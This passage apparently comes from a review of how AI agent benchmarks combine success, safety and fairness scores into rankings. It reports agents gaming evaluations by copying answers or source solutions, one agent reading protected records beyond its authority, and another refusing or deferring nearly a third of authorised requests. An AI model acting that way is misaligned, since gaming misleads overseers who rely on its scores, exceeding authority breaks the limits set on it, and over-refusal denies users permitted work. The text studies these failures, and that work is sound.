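| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
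| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 15.9% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM was the least capable of the eight agents, but it would rank second, ahead of Gemini, on a benchmark that counted only harm. Agents also looked safer when they couldn't see the screen. When the researchers removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the agents mostly did nothing useful.

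Tang and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't reliably predict safe choices, because success on ordinary tasks correlated at only 0.24 with conditional safety. With only eight agents, though, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.56 to 0.81. Comparing Claude with MobileAgent is more persuasive, since they had nearly the same success on ordinary tasks but very different conditional safety. *LiveClawBench* (2026) provides similar evidence for assistant tasks, though from only 12 cases. Its most capable model scored 51.3 on safety, while the safest scored 59.5.

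Conditional safety leaves out the moments when an agent did nothing useful. These moments differ from agent to agent, so a weak agent may be judged mainly on easy screens. Benchmarks should therefore report the rate of useful action alongside conditional safety.

Completion under policy gives a useless agent no credit, but agents with equal scores can have different faults, as they did on ShellBench. On *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authority, GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon tied on this kind of joint score. Astra explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of the requests it was authorised to carry out. Neon read protected records in 34.3% of the cases where it lacked authority, although it then refused the prohibited action every time. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety for an agent usually means doing the task within its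 limits, and that refusal is the extreme case, where no action is permitted.

### Agents with no gap because they reject or fail everyone

An agent can get good fairness scores just as easily this way. An agent that rejects every applicant has no acceptance gap and a flip rate of zero. It also satisfies equalized odds, because all its acceptance rates are zero. If it also gives everyone the same score, its AFB-Score on AgentFairBench is a perfect 1. Likewise, an agent that fails every task has no success gap between dialects or languages.

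Less extreme agents benefit too, because the overall rate limits the size of the gap. Take two groups of equal size and an overall rate r, which is the average of the two groups' rates. If r is below 50%, the gap is largest when one group gets everything, with a rate of 2r against zero. If r is above 50%, it is largest when one group has a rate of 100% and the other has 2r − 100%. So:

largest possible gap = 2r or 2(100% − r), whichever is smaller

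At an overall success rate of 5%, the gap can't exceed 10 points. The 11-point gap between speakers of Standard American English and AAVE on τ-bench, where the overall rate was about 45%, would be impossible for such an agent however badly it treated AAVE speakers. (If the favoured group is a small minority, the limit is higher.)

Real gaps shrink well before they reach the limit. Suppose a favoured name always doubles the odds of acceptance:

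| Rate for the other group | Rate for the favoured group | Gap in points | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 0.97 |

The name has the same effect on the odds in every row, but the gap between the groups' rates varies from 1 to nearly 17 percentage points. The ratio used in the four-fifths rule shows the bias clearly at low rates but not at high ones, where the rejection rates (5% against 2.6%) are more informative. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's rate as well as the gap, so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

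Where the right decisions are known, one more figure catches every agent that ignores the merits of the case:

discrimination between cases = share of qualified people accepted − share of unqualified people accepted

"Discrimination" here means telling good cases from bad ones, measured as the acceptance rate for qualified applicants minus the rate for unqualified ones. An agent that accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones scores 60 points. An agent that rejects everyone, accepts everyone or tosses a coin scores zero, though all three satisfy equalized odds. Evaluators should calculate the score for each group and report the lowest. For success gaps, reporting the success rate of the worst-served group serves the same purpose.

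An agent can also score well on reports and explanations by doing nothing and saying so. It makes only supported claims and has no consequential actions to leave out, so its transparency scores need to be read alongside its success rate.

### Whether more capable models are fairer

The largest possible success gap is zero both for an agent that fails every task and for one that completes every task. As agents improve from very poor to very good, their gaps could therefore widen and then narrow without any change in how even-handed they are. A rank correlation can miss this pattern, so the low correlations that Ren and colleagues found for three of their bias tests are weaker evidence of independence from capability than they look.

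Newer studies haven't found a consistent relation between these scores and capability. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how models' refusals of requests that would shift power depend on who is asking. It detected no change with capability in nationality bias across 24 models or in language bias across 22, though samples of that size are usually too small to detect a correlation below about 0.5. However, bias against AI agents did increase with capability. The odds ratio for refusing an AI agent compared with a human who made the same request rose by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation of capability. Whether that is unfair is debatable, since caution about giving power to an AI agent may be justified.

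Model size does not reliably predict fairness scores either. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) found little evidence that a search model's parameter count predicts how well it withstands changes in gendered wording. In HALF, the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

A company also cannot assume that an upgrade will remove a bias. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. The bias persisted in successor models, but its size and form changed significantly. Even a model called under the same identifier a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias. A fairness result therefore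 needs a date and a model version, and a new model needs a new test, even if it is much better at the work.

### Shortcuts that inflate the capability score

The capability score can be invalid too, though all these comparisons accept it as given. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, found in their logs that agents had looked up answers online. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks for such shortcuts. A language-model judge counted a case only if the benchmark left a shortcut open, the run's score depended on it, and the score overstated the agent's ability. Reading a hidden answer file without using it didn't count. The agent didn't have to exploit the shortcut intentionally, since a faulty grader can award the points by itself.

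The judge found misleading scores in 67.0% of the trajectories from Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution, and in 66.7% of those from AutoLab. It found none in five other sets. Outside Frontier Science, it found misleading scores in 100 of 1,891 trajectories, or 5.3%.

None of these figures is a general rate of cheating. The Frontier Science trajectories were the 494 passing runs out of 960, so about a third of all attempts had misleading scores. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the researchers examined only trajectories they had already picked out as suspicious. The judge also missed nine of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones in a set of 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science trajectories.

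To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues compared scores with and without the shortcut:

score inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In the five cases with a fair comparison, scores were inflated by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the others averaged 0.40. In a test the researchers built, a program had to work out which variables caused which, but the benchmark always listed causes before effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64. The inflation of 1.00 came from WildClawBench, whose grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

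Capability scores can be too low as well. On an airline benchmark, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving the database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so about half of its runs were recorded as failures without being graded. The gap closed once those runs were graded. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) reports that neighbouring agents at the top of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

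Such errors also affect whether safety appears separate from capability. Random error in the capability score weakens its correlation with other scores, so a safety score can look independent just because the capability score is noisy. Shortcuts could push the correlation either way. For example, an agent that copies answers might also break other rules, which would make capable agents look less safe than they are.

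*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends control submissions as part of a benchmark's quality checks. Before testing any real agent, designers could use them to check the added scores as well as the success score, by running an agent that does nothing, one that rejects everyone and one that labels everything unsafe. An empty submission would have exposed the fault in WildClawBench's grader immediately.

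## Combining the scores into one number or ranking

A buyer who compares agents on success, compliance and fairness may find that a different agent scores best on each, but still has to choose one. Many benchmarks therefore combine several metrics into a single number, called a composite score. The formula used can determine which agent ranks first.

### Three agents and seven calculations

Suppose three agents process grant applications. Success is the share of applications an agent processes correctly, compliance is the share of runs in which it breaks no rule, and parity is 1 minus the gap between two groups' acceptance rates.

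| Agent | Success | Compliance | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The next table shows these scores combined in seven ways. The last row adds a weak fourth agent, D, with scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20.

| Calculation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 | B |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.37 | B |
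| Harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | B |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | C |
| Mean with 60% of the weight on success, 20% on each of the others | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | A |
| Plain mean after rescaling each metric to the field's range | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.28 | A |
| The same, with D in the field | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | B |

Each agent wins in at least one row, although no agent's behaviour changes between rows. C wins when the agents are ranked by their minimum score, even though it isn't the best on any metric. Adding D changes the result from a win for A to a clear win for B.

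### What each formula assumes

A weighted mean sets a fixed exchange rate between metrics:

composite = w₁ × success + w₂ × compliance + w₃ × parity, where the weights add up to 1

With equal weights, one extra point of success makes up for one lost point of compliance, however low compliance already is. If success gets 60% of the weight and compliance and parity split the rest equally, one extra point of success makes up for three lost points of compliance. With the rest still split equally, A ranks above B only when success gets more than about 45% of the weight.

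C can't have the highest weighted mean, whatever the weights. Adding 40% of A's scores to 60% of B's gives 0.71, 0.78 and 0.92, which are all higher than C's scores, so either A or B always has a higher weighted mean than C. A buyer who wants an agent with no serious weakness might still prefer C, and a weighted mean can't reflect that preference.

If the scores are multiplied, halving one cancels out doubling another, and a zero on any metric makes the total zero. Raising a low score by one point helps more than raising a high one by the same amount. An extra point of compliance would increase A's product by 1.7%, while an extra point of success would increase it by 1.25%. Completion under policy combines success and compliance run by run, but it can't include parity, because a gap between groups can't be measured from a single run.

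The minimum allows no compensation between scores, because only an agent's weakest score counts. Agent A could raise its success rate to 100% without changing its combined score.

A harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, falls between the plain mean and the minimum. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, use one to score agents on 97 analysis tasks based on industrial quality-improvement projects. The agent has to run a series of statistical checks, and to stop or change course if a check shows that the next analysis would be invalid:

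score = harmonic mean of (method recall, method precision, numerical accuracy, route accuracy) × (1 − misuse) × integrity gate

Method recall is the share of the required analyses that the agent ran, and method precision reflects how many of the analyses it ran were required. Route accuracy is the share of correct decisions to continue, change course or stop. The misuse term penalises violated statistical assumptions, and the gate sets the whole score to zero if the agent uses withheld data.

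In one task, factory inspectors disagreed too often about which circuit boards to reject, even after the factory rewrote its criteria. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated the level of disagreement and wrote that the inspections were unreliable, but analysed the reject rates anyway. Its four scores were 1, 0.33, 1 and 0.5, which give a mean of 0.71, a harmonic mean of 0.57 and a minimum of 0.33. How to judge the run depends on whether correct arithmetic should make up for ignoring the result.

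### Units that only look comparable

Scores that all run from 0 to 1 can still measure different things. A parity of 0.90 means a ten-point gap between groups, while a compliance of 0.90 means one run in ten breaks a rule. Averaging them treats the two faults as equally bad. AgentFairBench's composite similarly gives equal weight to a flip rate, a score range and a gap in acceptance rates.

Even a single property can have several scales. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of one group and 5% of the other. If parity is 1 minus the difference, the agent scores 0.95. If parity is the ratio of the two rates, as in the four-fifths rule, it scores 0.50. Choosing one definition over the other changes a plain mean of three metrics by 0.15, which is more than the 0.03 gap between A and B.

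Rescaling seems to solve the problem by giving every metric the same range:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score in the field) ÷ (highest score in the field − lowest score in the field)

But dividing by the range changes the weights. The three agents' success scores span 15 points and their compliance scores span 30, so a point of success counts twice as much as a point of compliance. The nominally equal weights amount to about 48% for success, 24% for compliance and 29% for parity. Adding D, which performs very poorly on success, stretches the success range to 70 points. The weights become 27% for success, 48% for compliance and 25% for parity, and B takes the lead because compliance now counts most.

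A developer could exploit this by entering a weak agent alongside a strong one. HALF's fairness scores have the same weakness because they also depend on the other models in the test. Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by fixing both ends of each scale in advance, for example at the worst result they would tolerate and the best possible one. They still have to decide how many points of compliance a point of success is worth.

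### Treating metrics as voters

An evaluator can rank agents without converting the metrics to common units. Under *pairwise majority*, each metric counts as one vote, and one agent beats another if it does better on more metrics. A beats both B and C on success and parity, and B beats C on compliance and parity. The order is therefore A, B, C, although B had the highest plain mean.

The two methods disagree because votes ignore margins. A leads B by 15 points on success and 5 on parity, but trails by 30 on compliance. A wins the vote two to one, while B has the higher mean because of its 30-point lead. Voting works better when the units are meaningless, but worse when a large difference in rule-breaking matters more than a small difference in parity.

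Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose C's success rises from 0.70 to 0.82. C now beats A on success and compliance, A still beats B, and B still beats C. Whichever agent is ranked first, another agent beats it on most of the metrics. Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cycles are one symptom of a general difficulty. With at least three agents and two metrics, no rule that combines rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

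- *Universal domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering:* the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- *Weak Pareto:* if every metric ranks one agent above another, so does the overall ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship:* no single metric decides the overall order in every case.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the order of two agents depends only on how the metrics rank those two, not on which other agents are in the field.

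Pairwise majority violates social ordering. HELM's mean win rate always gives a ranking but violates independence. In the original example, A wins four of its six comparisons (two opponents on three metrics) and B wins three. If we add two weak agents that score slightly above A but below B on compliance, and below all the original agents on success and parity, B beats both on all three metrics, while A loses to both on compliance. B now wins nine of its 12 comparisons and A wins eight, so B moves ahead of A even though neither agent's scores have changed.

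Weighting the votes doesn't necessarily help. If success has 60% of the votes, it decides every comparison and is a dictator in Arrow's sense. In a weighted mean with the same weights, a large enough difference in compliance could still change the result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover a plain mean of scores on fixed scales, because the mean uses the size of each difference as well as the order. A plain mean never produces a cycle, and adding D doesn't change the ranking of the other three. These advantages depend on assuming that the units are comparable. A single task with widely spread scores can then dominate the total, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*.

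### How often real rankings cycle or flip

The theorem shows that these problems can occur, but not that they are common. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in HELM MMLU, which has results for 23 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The metrics covered accuracy and efficiency, such as response time and output length, but not fairness.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in the model comparisons for 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

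They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. Adding that model reversed the order of at least two of the original models in 44 subjects. In high-school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude, which pushed Claude further down the time ranking.

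These counts show that problems are easy to find, but they exaggerate how often a typical comparison would go wrong. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, and each subject had about 30,000 such combinations. When Gordienko and colleagues fixed the metrics as accuracy, time and length and compared 83 sets of models, some chosen and some random, the majority vote produced a coherent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%. In another 140 cases, one model still beat all the others, which is enough for a buyer who needs only a winner.

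### When coherent rankings return

Arrow's theorem assumes the rule must work for every combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only certain combinations. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns under which majority rule always produces a coherent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if someone can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, on either side, from its top-ranked model. A line from small to large models might work, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy peaking at a larger size. Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of models contains a group that every metric ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. Both patterns require an odd number of metrics. The remaining pattern is near-agreement, where any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

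Every metric ranks A either first or last, so the grant agents are group-separable, with A as one group and the others as the second. After C's success rises to 0.82, each agent ranks in the middle on one metric, so they are no longer group-separable and the cycle appears.

At least one of the patterns held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. This result is less encouraging because four of the six metrics were slight variations on whether the model's answer matched the correct one. Of the combinations that used only those four, 99% were single-peaked in every subject. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, 40% of individual comparisons were single-peaked and 54% were group-separable. The patterns are most common where the metrics nearly agree, so there is little to reconcile. Success, compliance and group gaps are probably more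 like the mix of accuracy and efficiency metrics, but these results don't establish how often they would cycle.

Rankings may also be coherent without any of these patterns, so Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing the majority vote directly. If the vote cycles, the evaluator checks whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator finds the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses from that shortlist based on the needs of the job. They tested this method on 80 datasets with seven classifiers, using accuracy and two measures of running time. It produced a full ranking on 40 datasets, a winner but no full ranking on 21, and a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers on 18 of the remaining 19.

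A coherent ranking can still depend on which questions the benchmark includes. When the questions were randomly resampled, the 3,825 coherent rankings kept the same top model in 87.1% of resamples on average, but the same full order in only 75.6%.

### Why varied metrics make rankings less stable

Fairness scores are worth adding to a benchmark because they can rank models differently than success rates do. Zhang and Hardt found that this kind of difference makes a combined ranking more fragile. They measured a benchmark's *diversity*, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings vary as much as random ones. They also measured its *sensitivity*, the most they could shift the overall ranking without changing the models' order on any task.

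The irrelevant change was adding other models for benchmarks that combine rankings, and mixing random labels into a task for benchmarks that average scores. Replacing half of a yes-or-no task's answer key with coin flips shrinks a ten-point lead to about five points, but the models' order on that task should stay the same. The task then counts half as much in the average, as if a designer had halved its weight.

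Zhang and Hardt compared seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, including HELM's fairness results. Benchmarks with more diversity, meaning more disagreement between tasks, were also more sensitive to changes. No benchmark had a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats a single task and one that ranks at random. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary updates to a leaderboard would usually affect it less. Their comparison concerns disagreement between tasks, but the same argument applies to metrics, since both involve combining conflicting rankings.

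Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the conflict. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules, including *plurality*, which counts first places, *Borda*, which gives points for every place, and *Copeland*, which subtracts an agent's pairwise defeats from its victories. The paper uses five rules to rerank the systems on two older language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. All five gave the same winner as the plain mean on GLUE, but three gave a different winner from the mean on SuperGLUE.

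The rules placed broadly the same systems near the top. Their full rankings differed much more, and their rank correlations with the ranking by mean score ranged from −0.05 to 0.41 on GLUE and from −0.50 to 0.24 on SuperGLUE. Some of this difference comes from ties, since plurality left 17 of SuperGLUE's 22 systems tied with at least one other. The results support using a composite to shortlist agents more than using it to separate eighth place from ninth.

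Rofin and colleagues also tested how much new systems affect a ranking by starting with two random systems and adding the rest one at a time. With the 30 systems on GLUE, these additions changed the Borda ranking about eight times on average but never changed the ranking by plain mean.

Voting also gives more weight to properties with more metrics. If a benchmark has five measures of fairness and one of success, fairness has five of the six votes and nearly always determines the result. Vote'n'Rank has an option that gives each group of related tasks the same total weight, however many tasks it contains, and an evaluator could do the same with groups of related metrics.

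### A composite that hardly depends on its formula

Changing the formula doesn't always change the ranking much. Peng and colleagues recalculated DMAIC-Bench's ranking of 13 agents with 11 other formulas. Ten of these replaced the harmonic mean with a plain mean, a geometric mean or a minimum, removed one of the penalties, doubled the weight on route accuracy, or changed the misuse term in one of four ways. All ten kept the same top three, moved no agent by more than two places, and had rank correlations of at least 0.98 with the original. The eleventh, which used route accuracy alone, had a correlation of 0.90 and moved agents by up to three places.

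This is good evidence that the DMAIC-Bench ranking doesn't depend on using the harmonic mean. It is weaker evidence about composites that include fairness, because DMAIC-Bench's components all describe how well an agent carried out the same analysis and so are likely to favour the same agents. Several components also hardly varied, which limits how much reweighting can change the order. No agent used withheld data, so the integrity gate had no effect, and misuse was above zero in only 19% of runs. Method recall ranged only from 0.92 to 1.00. Precision varied more, from 0.35 to 0.74.

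A stable ranking can also hide the most important result. When a failed check meant that they should stop or change course, all 13 agents made the right decision only 10% to 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest rate but ranked eighth overall. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra explicitly that stopping could count as completing the task, its correct decisions at these points rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The composite score rose from 0.66 to 0.72, which does not show that the agent had become much better at one decision and worse at the other.

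A ranking can stay the same under different weights but change with the choice of runs to include. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, ranked its models in the same order under four sets of weights when it averaged all sessions. But averaging only the measurable sessions changed which models came second, third and fourth, and raised a Qwen3 model's score, based on 41 such sessions, from 26.4 to 48.3.

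### How noise in a group gap enters the total

A small group gap is hard to measure, and its error passes into any composite that includes it. For a weighted mean:

error in the composite = weight × error in the gap ÷ width of the scale

If an evaluator tests an agent on 200 independent cases from each of two groups and the agent accepts about half of them, the measured gap between the groups' acceptance rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.05, or five points, from chance alone. When the gap is scored on a scale from 0 to 1 and given a weight of one third, this adds an error of 1.7 points to the composite, compared with B's lead over A of 3.3 points on the plain mean.

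Rescaling can make the error far larger. Suppose three agents treat both groups exactly alike. Chance alone will give them an average measured gap of about four points, and the best and worst of the three will typically differ by about five. In a plain mean with fixed scales, that difference moves the total score by 1.7 points. If the evaluator rescales parity to the range observed among these agents, the luckiest agent gets 1 and the unluckiest gets 0, so the same noise moves the total by a third of the maximum score.

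Rescaling exaggerates noise more as agents come closer to equal treatment, because the range of scores shrinks while the noise remains. Testing more cases doesn't fix this. With 800 cases per group, the gaps would be half as large, but rescaling would stretch them to fill the same range.

If the combined score is the minimum of the individual scores, the error in the parity score has no effect when parity is well above the other scores, but it changes the combined score by its full amount when parity is the lowest. If the scores are multiplied together, the error is multiplied by the other scores. An evaluator could reduce the error's effect by giving parity less weight, but fairness would then count for less because it is hard to measure, not because it is less important.

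The evaluator can resample the cases many times, keeping matched sets together, and recalculate the whole composite each time, including any rescaling. If A comes first in 55% of the resamples and B in 45%, the results don't establish a winner. An absolute gap also needs Lum and colleagues' correction for upward bias.

### Minimum thresholds

Instead of weighting the scores, a buyer can set thresholds for measures such as compliance and parity, remove every agent that falls short of one, and rank the rest by success. If the buyer requires a compliance of 0.70 and a parity of 0.65, A drops out and C wins. Raising the parity threshold to 0.75 also removes C, which leaves B. If the thresholds are 0.60 for compliance and 0.65 for parity, A qualifies and wins. Thresholds are value judgements just as much as weights are, but a buyer may find it easier to defend "no more than one run in ten may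 break a rule" than a weight of 23%.

The strongest reason for a threshold is that an average can conceal rare disasters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average three properties of agents: how consistent they are, how well they cope with disruptions, and how well their stated confidence predicts success. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint. Their safety score combines how often violations occur with how serious they are:

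safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99 on safety, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. If safety made up a quarter of the total, either agent would lose only 0.0025 compared with a perfectly safe one. An agent that deletes a customer's database in one task out of a hundred could make up that loss by being slightly more consistent. Since the two agents have the same safety score, a threshold should apply separately to serious violations.

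Thresholds also work for several risks at once. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places models in green, yellow or red zones for risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation and the green zone for self-replication, and the better result on self-replication didn't offset the worse one on manipulation.

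Measurement error can decide whether an agent near the pass mark passes or fails. With 200 cases per group and an acceptance rate of about 50%, an agent that treats both groups alike has a 32% chance of failing a five-point limit on the measured gap, and an agent with a true gap of ten points has a 16% chance of passing. It is safer to require the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Even an agent with a measured gap of zero would then need about 770 cases per group to pass, so a strict limit on a small test would reject nearly every agent.

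### Pareto fronts, user-set weights and profiles

An agent is on the Pareto front if no other agent scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. Finding the front requires no weights or common units. Here it excludes only D, which A, B and C all beat on every metric. The buyer still has to make the difficult choice among the other three.

Pareto fronts become less useful as metrics are added, because they exclude fewer agents. If ten agents' scores on different metrics are unrelated, about three of them will be on the front with two metrics, five with three metrics, and eight with five. Noise can put more agents on the front, since an agent that is worse than another on every metric may score better on parity by chance.

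A leaderboard can narrow the choice further by letting users enter their own weights, since a hospital and a games company may reasonably want different ones. Designers can also show which conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. In the example, B has a higher weighted mean than A whenever compliance has more than a third of the weight, and A has the higher mean whenever compliance has less than a seventh. A buyer who knows only that compliance should get at least half the weight can therefore choose B. Across all possible sets of weights, B has the higher mean for 57% and A for 43%.

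*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for agents that control robots, gives equal weight to four areas of governance by default and reports each area separately. It recommends a simpler check, in which evaluators test at least three sets of weights and flag any agents whose rank changes. This would reveal the reversal between A and B if one of the sets gave enough weight to success.

An unaggregated profile, which lists each score separately, preserves the most information, but readers faced with 40 columns may look only at the success rate. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a smaller set of metrics that represents the full list. For example, if an agent ranks first on 23 of 100 metrics, designers can require it to rank first on at least two of the metrics they keep.

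A representative list could still leave out fairness. With the same settings, an agent that ranks first on nine metrics, all of them about fairness, is not guaranteed to rank first on any metric in the shorter list. Procaccia and colleagues also describe a version that lets designers specify groups of metrics the list must represent. Anyone shortening a profile that includes fairness would need that version, because most benchmarks have far more measures of capability than of fairness.

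### The case for and against a single number

The practical argument for a composite score is that people have to choose between agents. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes an Agent Performance Index that would combine all of its metrics into one weighted score to make comparison easier. A buyer given only separate scores has to combine them anyway, probably by intuition, and may not notice how much weight each one got. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

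A composite can also put pressure on developers, who could otherwise advertise first place on success and ignore a separate fairness column. If fairness affects the headline rank, a large gap between groups counts against them. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, uses its formula in this way. Its score is a weighted sum of whether the agent prevented harm, recognised the threat and completed the user's task, with the largest weight on preventing harm.

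Developers can raise a combined score by improving whatever is easiest. Under a plain mean, A can match B's score by raising its success rate from 0.80 to 0.90, while still breaking a rule in 40% of runs. Under a product, it would need a success rate of about 0.92. Only the minimum or a threshold would force A to work on compliance. Developers can also train on the benchmark's data, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as a way of manipulating the combined ranking, similar to manipulating an election. A composite that includes fairness can also reward levelling down.

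Readers may also misunderstand what a composite measures. *AgentPulse* (2026) combines benchmark results with signals such as how widely people use an agent and what they say about it. Across 11 agents, its composite had a correlation of only 0.03 with SWE-bench scores. Some of the most capable agents were closed-source products whose adoption the researchers couldn't observe, which lowered their totals. The low correlation isn't an error, because AgentPulse set out to measure more than capability. But readers would be wrong to assume that the top-ranked agent is the best programmer, and they could only discover the mistake by checking the separate scores.
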